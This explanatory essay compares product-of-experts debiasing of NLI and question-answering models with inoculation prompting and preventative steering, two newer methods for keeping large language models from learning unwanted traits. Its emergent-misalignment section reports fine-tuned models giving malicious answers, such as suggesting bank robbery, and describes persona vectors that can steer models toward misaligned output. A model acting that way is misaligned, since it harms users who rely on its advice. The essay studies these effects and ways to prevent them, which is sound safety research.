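# Product-of-experts debiasing and shortcut absorption as precedents for inoculation prompting and preventative steering

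## What is a shortcut, and what do the old and new methods have in common?

Machine-learning models often learn *shortcuts*, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. From 2019 on, researchers in natural language processing tried to prevent this with a method called product-of-experts debiasing. They built a crude model that used only the shortcut, trained their main model in combination with it, and then discarded the crude model.

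Two similar methods appeared in 2025 for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both try to keep a model from learning an unwanted *trait*, a general behavioural tendency such as flattering the user or answering in Spanish. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer trains the model with an instruction to show the trait, then removes the instruction after training. In *preventative steering*, the developer adds a vector for the trait to the model's internal activity during training, then removes the vector afterward.

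### A shortcut in natural language inference

Some of the best-studied shortcuts come from natural language inference. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, *contradiction* if it makes the hypothesis definitely false, and *neutral* if the hypothesis might be true. The two large datasets for the task are SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), with about 570,000 pairs, and MultiNLI (or MNLI), which adds genres such as fiction, letters and telephone speech. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, each worker received an image caption as the premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label.

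People who write many sentences like this fall into habits. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measured which words go with which label. Negations such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" are strongly associated with contradiction, general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" with entailment, and clauses that add a cause or purpose with neutral. Some of this may come from the instructions, because SNLI's sample answers for workers already contained "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about catching a stick.

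A model can therefore do fairly well without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses, and it chose the right label for 67% of SNLI, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached about 53%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network on ten datasets. It reached 69% on SNLI and beat the most-common-label guess on six of the ten. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gives 57.7% for a small pretrained network on SNLI, but the paper's results table lists 45.8% for the hypothesis-only model, so the 2018 figures are safer to use. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in hypotheses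 written by language models instead of crowd workers.

The labels can still be correct. "Nobody is sleeping" does contradict "A person is sleeping". But "nobody" appears in contradictions far more often than it should, so a model that relies on the word will wrongly predict a contradiction when the premise describes an empty room and the hypothesis is "Nobody is in the room". Deleting examples to fix this is difficult, because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which is a new shortcut. This is one reason to change the training method instead of the data.

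### Test sets that expose shortcuts

An *in-distribution test*, on data like the training data, cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Researchers need an *out-of-distribution test*, on data where the shortcut no longer holds. Gururangan and colleagues approximated this by splitting the existing test sets. They put the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right into an "Easy" set and the rest into a "Hard" set. The best of the three full models they tried scored 93.4% on Easy SNLI and 72.7% on Hard SNLI.

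The test set that matters most in the debiasing literature is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built from scratch. It targets a different shortcut, the overlap of words between the two sentences. A model might assume that a premise entails

- any hypothesis made of the premise's words ("The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor"),
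- any unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced"), or
- any complete grammatical unit within it ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept").

All three inferences are wrong, but the assumptions behind them usually lead to the correct label in training. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in the MNLI training set that support the first assumption and 261 that contradict it.

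For each assumption, HANS has five sentence templates on which the assumption gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. It includes 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. There are two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gets 50%. HANS uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each grammatical pattern the templates need, so that unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a model's errors. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then a leading language model, did well on MNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs where the assumptions fail, the models mostly scored below 10%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

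Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, the paper at the centre of the older literature, used HANS and several test sets from question answering:

- VQA-CP, for questions about images, reshuffles the data so that typical answers change. "Tennis" is the commonest answer to "What sport…" questions in training, "skiing" in the test.
- Adversarial SQuAD adds distracting sentences to the passage in which the model must find the answer.
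- TriviaQA-CP asks about kinds of entities that the training questions left out.

Adding HANS-like sentences to the training data could improve a model's score on HANS. Clark and colleagues wanted to see whether knowing about the shortcut was enough, without any examples from the test.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. For each label the model computes a score, called a logit and written z below. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

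pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The *cross-entropy loss* then penalises the model according to the probability it gave to the right label:

L = −log p(right label)

If the first label is right the loss is 0.41, and if the third is right it is 2.41. The *gradient* gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One can think of the gradient as the pressure on the weights to change. At the logits it takes a very simple form:

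∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

where y is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. When the right label has probability 0.67, its logit gets an upward push of 0.33. At 0.99 the push is only 0.01.

Once the word "nobody" has raised the probability of "contradiction" to 0.99, further training on the example barely changes the model, so it does little to teach the model to compare the two sentences. The few examples that contradict a shortcut still train the model away from it, but they may be too rare, or the model may fit them with another shortcut. Of the 261 cases McCoy and colleagues found in MNLI that contradict the overlap shortcut, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can fit those 133 with a rule about negation and keep the overlap shortcut.

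To debias a model, Clark and colleagues first train a *bias-only model*, which predicts answers from the shortcut alone. For the hypothesis shortcut, this could be a model that sees only the hypothesis; for HANS, it has to use the words that the two sentences share. They then train the *main model*, computing the loss on the two models' combined prediction. The simplest way to combine them is a *product of experts*, which multiplies their probabilities and rescales the result. Where the bias-only model already makes the right answer likely, training puts little pressure on the main model to learn the shortcut. At test time they use the main model alone.

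Here, the *absorber* is whatever supplies the shortcut or trait during training and is then removed. *Absorption* means the main model learns less of the shortcut or trait because the absorber already supplies it.

### Emergent misalignment

The newer methods deal with side effects of *fine-tuning*, in which a developer takes a trained language model and trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The loss is the same as before, except that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the "labels" are all the tokens in its vocabulary. Many of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. In place of a weight matrix W the model uses

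W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices whose shared dimension, the rank, is small. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 has about 1.6% as many numbers. Because the adapter is separate from W, a developer can detach it again.

Fine-tuning can teach a model much more than the developer intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. They called this broad misalignment from narrow bad training data *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.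 The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded the model for wrong answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions.

A model trained on bad car advice may go on to suggest bank robbery because it already has representations of malicious characters, learned from ordinary text. On this leading account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens those representations. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o and could raise or lower misalignment by steering the model along it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

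On this account, "be a malicious character" resembles a shortcut in that it is a ready-made pattern that fits the training data and then shows up where nobody wants it. But in SNLI the labels are correct and the model reaches them in a bad way, whereas in the insecure-code data the answers themselves are bad. Traits also have no correct labels to check against, so a developer has to decide which parts of the data the model should learn.

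### Inoculation prompting and preventative steering

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) arrived at inoculation prompting at about the same time, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan suggested the name to both teams. The developer leaves the answers in the fine-tuning data unchanged but adds an instruction to the prompts that asks for the unwanted trait. If every answer is in Spanish and in capitals, the instruction might be "You always speak in Spanish." After fine-tuning, the developer removes the instruction and hopes the model will answer in English, still in capitals. The reasoning is the same as in the last section's arithmetic. If the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training on the data does less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

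Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the instruction with a vector. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each token has a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. The numbers at any point are the model's *activations*. To find a *persona vector*, researchers average the activations over responses that show a trait, do the same for responses that show its opposite, and subtract the second average from the first. During fine-tuning they add the vector v, multiplied by a strength ε, to the activations h:

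h′ = h + εv

Preventative steering pushes the model *towards* a trait during training by adding the trait's vector, so that fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction. Developers leave the vector out after training. To steer a finished model away from a trait, they subtract the vector, as *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) does in its comparison of the two approaches.

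### The common pattern

Side by side, the three methods look like this:

| Method | Absorber | Where it acts during training | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product-of-experts debiasing | A bias-only model | On the output probabilities | The main model alone |
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that asks for the trait | In the input text | The fine-tuned model, with ordinary prompts |
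| Preventative steering | A vector for the trait | In the residual stream | The fine-tuned model, without the vector |

In each method, the developer supplies the unwanted feature during training and stops supplying it afterwards. Researchers have already linked the newer methods to each other. In a blog post about their paper, Wichers and colleagues write that preventative steering can be viewed as a variant of inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a version in which the absorber is a LoRA adapter, and traces the whole family to the single principle of giving training an "alternative explanation" for the unwanted behaviour. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) calls both the prompt and the vector a "defensive object", but tests whether they work in the same way.

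None of these four papers on the newer methods cites Clark and colleagues (2019), so the parallel with product-of-experts debiasing rests on comparing the methods. The closest connection is an experiment by Wichers and colleagues on a classic shortcut. They fine-tuned a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mention ambiance always score 3 or 4 and all others score 2 or less. The inoculation prompt described this pattern, and they reversed the pattern in the test data.

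The methods also differ mechanically, which could matter a great deal. A bias-only model is separate from the main model, and its predictions stay fixed while the main model trains. A prompt or a vector makes no predictions of its own and works only through the network being fine-tuned, so its effect can drift during training. Researchers have studied since 2019 when a bias-only model protects the main model and when it fails or does harm. It is unclear whether those lessons also apply to a prompt or a vector, or whether the methods are similar only in outline.

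## How does a product of experts keep a model from learning a shortcut?

Multiplying models together predates debiasing. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed it to model complicated data, such as images of handwritten digits, with several simple models called "experts". Each expert gives every possible outcome a probability. A mixture, the more familiar way to combine such models, takes a weighted average of their probabilities. An average can't be sharper than the sharpest model in it, but a product can, because any one expert can rule out an outcome by giving it a very low probability. Hinton suggests modelling sentences with one expert that makes the tenses agree and another that makes the verb agree with its subject, so that neither has to cover the rest of the grammar.

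Hinton used the whole product as the finished model, but Clark and colleagues used the product only during training and then kept one of its two experts, the main model.

### The two stages

In the first stage, Clark and colleagues build a separate bias-only model for each shortcut. For HANS, the model is a linear classifier with five features, such as whether every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. For VQA-CP, its only input is the question type, one of 65 categories such as "What color is". For Adversarial SQuAD, the model scores each sentence of the passage by the words that sentence shares with the question. Any predictor can serve as the bias-only model if it performs well on the training data and badly where the shortcut fails.

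All of these require the researchers to know the shortcut in advance. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, removed that requirement by using a small network as the bias-only model, with 4 million parameters against the main model's 110 million, on the theory that a weak model learns mostly shortcuts. They trained it on MNLI and looked at 1,000 examples that it got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted "contradiction" on 46% of them, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation, and "entailment" on 51%, mostly when the two sentences shared many words. So the small network had learned both of the best-known shortcuts in the dataset without the researchers specifying them.

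In the second stage, the bias-only model's weights stay fixed. For each training example it produces a list of probabilities b, one for each class, and the main model produces its own list p. The combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The softmax takes the exponential of each sum, and exp(log p + log b) is p times b, so the formula amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities class by class and rescaling:

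p̂ⱼ = pⱼbⱼ / Σₖ pₖbₖ

Training computes the loss on p̂. If b gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, p̂ does too, whatever the main model predicts. Their bias-only model for VQA-CP sometimes produced zeros, so they added a learned amount to its probabilities.

The main model always sees the whole input, including the shortcut. It can still use the word "nobody", but the method removes most of the benefit of learning to do so.

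### The Bayesian justification

Clark and colleagues also give a probabilistic argument for multiplying, as opposed to combining the models in some other way. Write c for the label, s for the shortcut features of an example and r for the rest of the example. The goal is a model of p(c | r), the probability of each label given everything except the shortcut. One usually can't train such a model directly, because one can't cut the shortcut out of the input. Deleting "nobody" from a sentence changes what the sentence means. The argument therefore starts from the probability of the label given the whole example:

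1. p(c | x) = p(c | s, r)
2. ∝ p(c | r) · p(s | c, r)
3. = p(c | r) · p(s | c)
4. = p(c | r) · p(c | s) · p(s) / p(c)
5. ∝ p(c | r) · p(c | s) / p(c)

Line 1 only splits the example into its two parts. Line 2 applies Bayes' rule while holding r fixed. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The omitted factor is the same for every label, so it disappears in the rescaling.

The assumption is in line 3, which replaces p(s | c, r) with p(s | c). This is correct only if the shortcut and the rest of the example are independent given the label. Among contradictions, for example, pairs with "nobody" in the hypothesis must otherwise look just like pairs without it. That would be false if, say, crowd workers wrote "nobody" mostly when the caption described a crowd. If the assumption fails badly enough, the main model can learn to counteract the bias-only model.

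Line 4 applies Bayes' rule again, to p(s | c), and line 5 drops p(s), which is the same for every label. This leaves the product of p(c | r), which is the target, and p(c | s) / p(c), which a bias-only model can estimate. If the bias-only model supplies the second factor and training makes the product match the data, the main model should learn the first.

Clark and colleagues leave out the division by p(c), for different reasons on different datasets. In MNLI the three labels are about equally common, so dividing changes little. In VQA they wanted the main model to lose its preference for common answers anyway. In the question-answering datasets the bias-only model picks a position in a passage, and it can't easily capture how common an answer is.

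*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same result as a division. The main model that minimises the loss gives probabilities proportional to p(c | x) / b, the full prediction divided by the bias-only prediction. Suppose the word "nobody" alone makes contradiction 0.8 likely and the other two labels 0.1 each, while the rest of the sentence pair makes neutral 0.6 likely and the others 0.2 each. Multiplying these probabilities and rescaling gives about 0.67 for contradiction, 0.25 for neutral and 0.08 for entailment, so an ordinary model that fits the training data perfectly would answer "contradiction". Dividing by the bias-only probabilities and rescaling recovers 0.6 for neutral and 0.2 for each of the others, so the debiased model answers "neutral". The division works only if the bias-only model's probabilities are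 accurate.

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) makes the same independence assumption and describes what goes wrong at test time. The link between the shortcut and the label, p(c | s), changes, while the link between the label and the rest of the example stays the same. This is a good reason to discard the bias-only model after training, since that model supplies p(c | s).

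### The gradient

The Bayesian argument describes where training should end up. The gradient shows how it gets there. Let z be the main model's logits and t the right class. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same number from each of them, and the rescaling cancels that number, so the combined prediction is

p̂ⱼ = bⱼ exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ bₖ exp(zₖ)

and the loss is

L = −log p̂ₜ = −zₜ − log bₜ + log Σₖ bₖ exp(zₖ)

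Now differentiate with respect to one logit zⱼ. The first term gives −1 if j is the right class and 0 otherwise. The second term doesn't contain z, so it gives nothing. The third gives bⱼ exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ bₖ exp(zₖ), which is p̂ⱼ again. Therefore

∂L/∂zⱼ = p̂ⱼ − yⱼ

with y as in the formula for ordinary training. The only difference is that the *combined* probability takes the place of the main model's own. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, point out its two extremes. If the bias-only model is certain and right, the gradient is zero and the main model ignores the example. If the bias-only model gives every class the same probability, training proceeds as though it weren't there.

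Take a main model that has learned nothing yet and gives each of three classes a probability of 1/3. The combined prediction is then just b. Suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody" and the bias-only model gives contradiction 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The training pushes on the main model's three logits are as follows, with a plus sign for upward:

| Training | Right answer | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
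|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | Contradiction | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Main model alone | Neutral | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Product of experts | Contradiction | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Product of experts | Neutral | −0.90 | +0.95 | −0.05 |

In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct logit has magnitude 0.67 whether the shortcut works or fails. In a product of experts, the magnitude falls to 0.10 when the shortcut works and rises to 0.95 when it fails, so an example where the shortcut fails has more than nine times the weight of one where it works.

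The effect on the shortcut is clearer over many examples. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "nobody", of which 90 are contradictions, 5 are neutral and 5 are entailed, and the bias-only model correctly gives contradiction a probability of 0.90. In ordinary training, the 90 contradictions push the contradiction logit up by a total of 60 and the other 10 examples push it down by about 3, so the model quickly learns to associate "nobody" with contradiction. In the product, the 90 contradictions push it up by 90 × 0.10 = 9 and the other 10 push it down by 10 × 0.90 = 9, so a weight that responds only to "nobody" gets no net push. The main model is still pushed to distinguish the 10 exceptions from the 90 ordinary cases, which requires using something other than "nobody".

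So absorption depends on the exceptions as much as on the easy examples. The pressure from the exceptions also lasts longer than in ordinary training. Suppose the main model has improved and gives the right answer, neutral, a probability of 0.8. Trained alone, it would now get a push of only 0.20 on that logit. When it is combined with a bias-only model that still gives contradiction a probability of 0.9, the combined probability of neutral is about 0.30, so the push is 0.70. Sanh and colleagues describe this as making up for the weak model's mistake. They checked that MNLI contains examples their small network gets confidently wrong, because those examples push the main model away from relying on the shortcut.

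He and colleagues consider the case where the shortcut gives the right answer on every training example and the bias-only model predicts all of them perfectly. The gradient is then zero everywhere, so the main model learns nothing, and only new or altered data can help. Even when the shortcut has some exceptions, Clark and colleagues note that the method in effect shrinks the training set, because the main model learns little from examples the bias-only model already solves. They suggest that an ideal method would make the main model solve those examples too, in some other way. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, found in a related method that the main model could get too little data for some labels to learn them properly. They therefore use all the data early in training and shift gradually towards the hard examples.

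### Other ways to combine the two models

He and colleagues arrived at the same method from a different direction, as *residual fitting*. They call it DRiFt, for "Debias by Residual Fitting". They first train a biased classifier, then add its logits to those of a second classifier and train the second to supply whatever the first one lacks. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so this is a product of experts. They also rewrite the loss in an informative way. Apart from a constant, it equals

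−log pₜ + log Σₖ bₖpₖ

The first term is the main model's ordinary loss. The second is a penalty that grows as the main model puts more probability on the classes the biased model favors. If the biased model's probabilities b are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the sum inside the second logarithm is 0.33 for a uniform main model and 0.82 for one that copies b. The smaller gradients slowed training, so He et al. trained BERT for 8 passes through the data instead of 4, and their other models for 80 instead of 30.

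The product can also cover several shortcuts at once, by adding the log-probabilities of several bias-only models to log p. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues do this for the hypothesis and overlap shortcuts. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) does it for three shortcuts, including sentence length. Liu and colleagues call the approach a "mixture of experts", which is misleading because the formula multiplies the models' probabilities instead of averaging them as a mixture would.

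Clark and colleagues' second method, the *learned mixin*, deals with cases where the independence assumption is too strong. It lets the main model adjust how much the bias-only model counts on each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

The gate g(x) is the number softplus(w · h), where h is the main model's last hidden layer, w is a learned vector, and softplus(a) = log(1 + eᵃ). The softplus keeps the gate above zero, so the model can't reverse the shortcut's ranking of the answers. A gate of 1 gives the plain product. A gate of 0.5 softens bias-only probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, and a gate of 2 sharpens them to about 0.994, 0.003 and 0.003. On VQA, where "no" is the typical answer to questions beginning "Is this a", the gate was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?"

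The gate brings a new problem. The main model can set it near zero and learn the shortcut itself, in which case the bias-only model absorbs nothing. This happened on Adversarial SQuAD, where the gate averaged 0.13 in one setting. To prevent it, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

R = λ · H(softmax(g(x) · log b))

H is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, so penalizing it pushes the gate to keep the bias-only prediction sharp. The penalty raised the average gate in the same setting to 5.16. This version, called learned-mixin +H, requires tuning the penalty strength λ. That value was chosen on the test set because no suitable validation data was available, which weakens the evidence for this version. Xiong and colleagues add that their division result no longer holds with the gate, so even an accurate bias-only model doesn't guarantee the right main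 model.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues keep the plain product but train both models at the same time. This saves a training run and lets the two models share parts, such as the network that encodes the sentences. The bias-only model's own loss doesn't update any shared weights, because that would teach the shared part the shortcut.

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) also trains everything together but isn't a product of experts. It adds a branch to a visual question answering model that sees only the question. The branch gives every possible answer a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the main model's score for that answer *before* the softmax. Most bananas in the training data are yellow, so for "What color is the banana?" the branch gives yellow a high value, 0.8 in the paper's illustration. This lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06 when the banana is yellow and raises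 it from 0.69 to 1.20 when it is green. A second loss trains the branch to answer from the question alone, without updating the question encoder it shares with the main model. RUBi removes the branch after training.

In RUBi and in joint training, the component that absorbs the shortcut changes while the main model learns. In that respect, both methods are closer to inoculation prompting and preventative steering than Clark and colleagues' version is.

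### Changing the weights or the targets

A simpler method uses the bias-only model to weight each example. Clark and colleagues' *reweighting* baseline multiplies the ordinary loss by 1 − bₜ, where bₜ is the probability the bias-only model assigns to the right answer. An example gets a weight of 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 0.95 if it is 0.05. The weights resemble the pushes in the worked example, but training no longer combines the bias-only model's predictions with the main model's. Nothing supplies the shortcut during training, so this isn't absorption in the strict sense.

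Reweighting changes the size of each example's push but not its direction, while the product pushes hardest against the particular wrong answer that the shortcut suggests. In the example with 100 hypotheses, reweighting leaves a net upward push of about 3 on the contradiction logit, compared with 57 in ordinary training and 0 in the product. Weighting by 1/bₜ, another method that Xiong and colleagues discuss, would bring it to exactly 0. Clark and colleagues also built a dataset in which an added token usually ruled out one wrong label. The bias-only model gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal and reweighting had little effect.

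The *debiased focal loss* of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalises this scheme:

L = −(1 − bₜ)^γ · log pₜ

Debiased focal loss adapts the focal loss, a 2017 method that gives less weight to examples a classifier already handles well. The debiased version bases the weight on the bias-only model's predictions instead of the classifier's. Setting the exponent γ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives Clark and colleagues' reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use 2 by default. Compared with a γ of 1, this lowers an example's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 when the bias-only model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, but only from 0.95 to about 0.90 when that probability is 0.05.

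The name "product of experts" is also misleading in Mathew (2026), where it refers to a form of reweighting. Mathew divides each example's loss by a power of the bias-only model's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any label, right or wrong. An example that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong therefore loses as much weight as one it gets right with the same confidence. In a true product of experts, the confidently wrong examples would have the strongest effect on training.

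The last variant keeps every example at full weight and changes the answer that the main model has to match. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, call it *confidence regularisation*. They first train a "teacher", a model of the same design as the main model, in the ordinary way. They then raise the teacher's probabilities q to a power and rescale them:

qⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ qₖ^(1−β)

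where β is the bias-only probability of the right answer. The main model trains on these softened probabilities instead of the labels. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer 0.96 and the other two 0.02 each. If β is 0.9, the targets become about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, so the main model learns to give the right answer with little confidence. If β is 0.05, the first target stays at about 0.95. Utama and colleagues designed the method so that the main model would still learn from examples the shortcut can solve, and it has no settings to tune.

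## How much did it help where the shortcut no longer works?

Product-of-experts debiasing usually helped on tests where the shortcut fails. On the main benchmarks, the plain method gained 1 to 10 percentage points but often lost a little accuracy on data like the training data. The best-known gains are larger, at 12 points in visual question answering and 9 in reading comprehension. They come from the learned mixin, a variant with an entropy penalty, and Clark and colleagues chose the strength of that penalty using the test sets.

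### Question answering and HANS

Each benchmark needed its own bias-only model. The TriviaQA-CP training set leaves out every question about places (or, in a second version, people), so an ordinary model can learn that the answer is never a place. The bias-only model here receives only the labels that a standard tool assigns to names of people, places and organisations in the passage.

The table gives Clark and colleagues' results in percent. The last column lists in-distribution scores for the same three models in the same order.

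| Test | What the bias-only model uses | Ordinary training | Plain product | Learned mixin with penalty | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | Question type | 39.2 | 39.9 | 52.1 | Not reported |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Words each sentence shares with the question | 42.5 | 47.2 | 51.8 | 80.6, 78.6, 75.9 |
| TriviaQA-CP, places | Name labels | 41.2 | 44.4 | 47.8 | 59.3, 60.0, 57.7 |
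| TriviaQA-CP, people | Name labels | 39.7 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.3, 55.2, 54.8 |
| HANS, with BERT | Words the two sentences share | 62.4 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 84.2, 83.0, 84.0 |

The plain product barely helped on VQA-CP. The learned mixin did much better, probably because question types vary so much in how strongly they predict the answer. Its gate tracked these differences closely, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the test data between the gate's value and the bias-only model's expected accuracy.

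On HANS, by contrast, simple reweighting beat every combined model, reaching 69.2%, and MNLI accuracy fell only to 83.5%. But reweighting gained less than 1 point on VQA-CP and lost a point on Adversarial SQuAD, so its success on HANS doesn't generalise.

The gains usually came with lower scores on ordinary data. The version that gained 9 points on Adversarial SQuAD lost almost 5 on ordinary SQuAD questions. Some loss is expected, because the shortcut does help on ordinary questions. The paper's largest gain was on VQA-CP, but it gives no in-distribution score there, so the size of any loss is unknown.

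### What tuning on the test set does to the numbers

Developers normally choose a method's settings on validation data before using the test set. This is difficult in debiasing, because a model that relies on the shortcut scores well on validation data drawn from the training distribution. Clark and colleagues chose their penalty strengths on the test sets, and the values ranged from 0.03 on HANS to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD. Without the test set, a developer would have had little basis for choosing a value in that range.

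How much this matters depends on the benchmark. On VQA-CP, the learned mixin without the penalty has nothing to tune and still gains 9.5 of the 12.9 points. On Adversarial SQuAD, the same method without the penalty gains nothing, so the fair comparison is the plain product, which gains 4.6 points.

Even that figure depends on knowledge of the test. The researchers left pronouns and numbers out of the bias-only model because they knew that the distracting sentences never share those with the question. The plain product gains 1.9 points with a bias-only model that counts all words. So the gain on this benchmark ranges from about 2 to 9 points, depending on how much knowledge of the test one allows.

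Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported results with and without tuning on HANS, the test set. With its default exponent of 2, their debiased focal loss scored 69.3%, 7.4 points above ordinary training (61.9%). For a fair comparison with Clark and colleagues, they then tried five exponents and kept the one that scored best on HANS. This added another 2.7 points, raising the score to 72.0%, but lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.0% to 82.8%.

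### Inference and fact verification

A single HANS score hides large changes in opposite directions. With Clark and colleagues' plain product, BERT's accuracy rose from 26% to 71% on the non-entailed pairs, where the overlap shortcut fails, but fell from 98% to 65% on the entailed pairs. A model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 100% on the non-entailed pairs and 0% on the entailed ones, so the 45-point gain is misleading on its own. The 5.5-point rise in the average is a better measure of how much better the model got at telling the two kinds apart.

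DRiFt, a method from He and colleagues, achieved a better balance. Its biased classifier used hand-built features such as word overlap, negation and length. The HANS results are reported as F1, which combines the share of a class's pairs that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. On the three kinds of non-entailed HANS pair, BERT's F1 rose from 8, 0 and 12 to 71, 41 and 61. Its F1 on entailed pairs also rose, by 5 to 10 points. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

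Two older networks without BERT's pretraining lost much more accuracy. With the same features, one fell from 78.1% to 68.9% on MNLI and the other from 72.2% to 58.8%. On SNLI, BERT fell from 90.8% to 86.5%, and the older networks lost about 9 and 10 points. When the biased classifier used only the hypothesis, BERT lost 1 point on SNLI and 0.2 on MNLI.

He and colleagues also tried simply deleting every training example that the biased classifier got right. With the hand-built features, this lowered BERT to 51.7% on MNLI and its F1 on entailed HANS pairs to 10 or below. It is therefore clearly better to keep the easy examples and reduce their influence.

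Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues added a new task, fact verification. In the FEVER dataset, a model receives a claim and some evidence from Wikipedia and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Crowd-written claims contain giveaways much like those in SNLI, so the bias-only model receives only the claim. In the out-of-distribution test, FEVER Symmetric, each claim appears with each label, which makes the claim alone useless. These are their results for BERT with the plain product, without any tuning on the test sets:

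| Test | What the bias-only model uses | Ordinary training | Product | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI Hard | Hypothesis | 80.5 | 82.2 | 90.5, 90.1 |
| MNLI Hard | Hypothesis | 77.6 | 79.2 | 84.5, 84.9 |
| HANS | Overlap and similarity | 61.9 | 66.3 | 84.5, 84.2 |
| FEVER Symmetric | Claim | 56.5 | 66.3 | 86.0, 86.5 |

Fact verification is the clearest success in the older literature, with a gain of almost 10 points and no loss on ordinary data. The gains on the Hard sets are small by comparison. There too, a weaker network had larger gains and larger losses. On SNLI, product of experts raised the accuracy of InferSent, a pre-BERT model, from 68.9% to 73.7% on the Hard set and lowered it from 84.2% to 80.4% on the full test.

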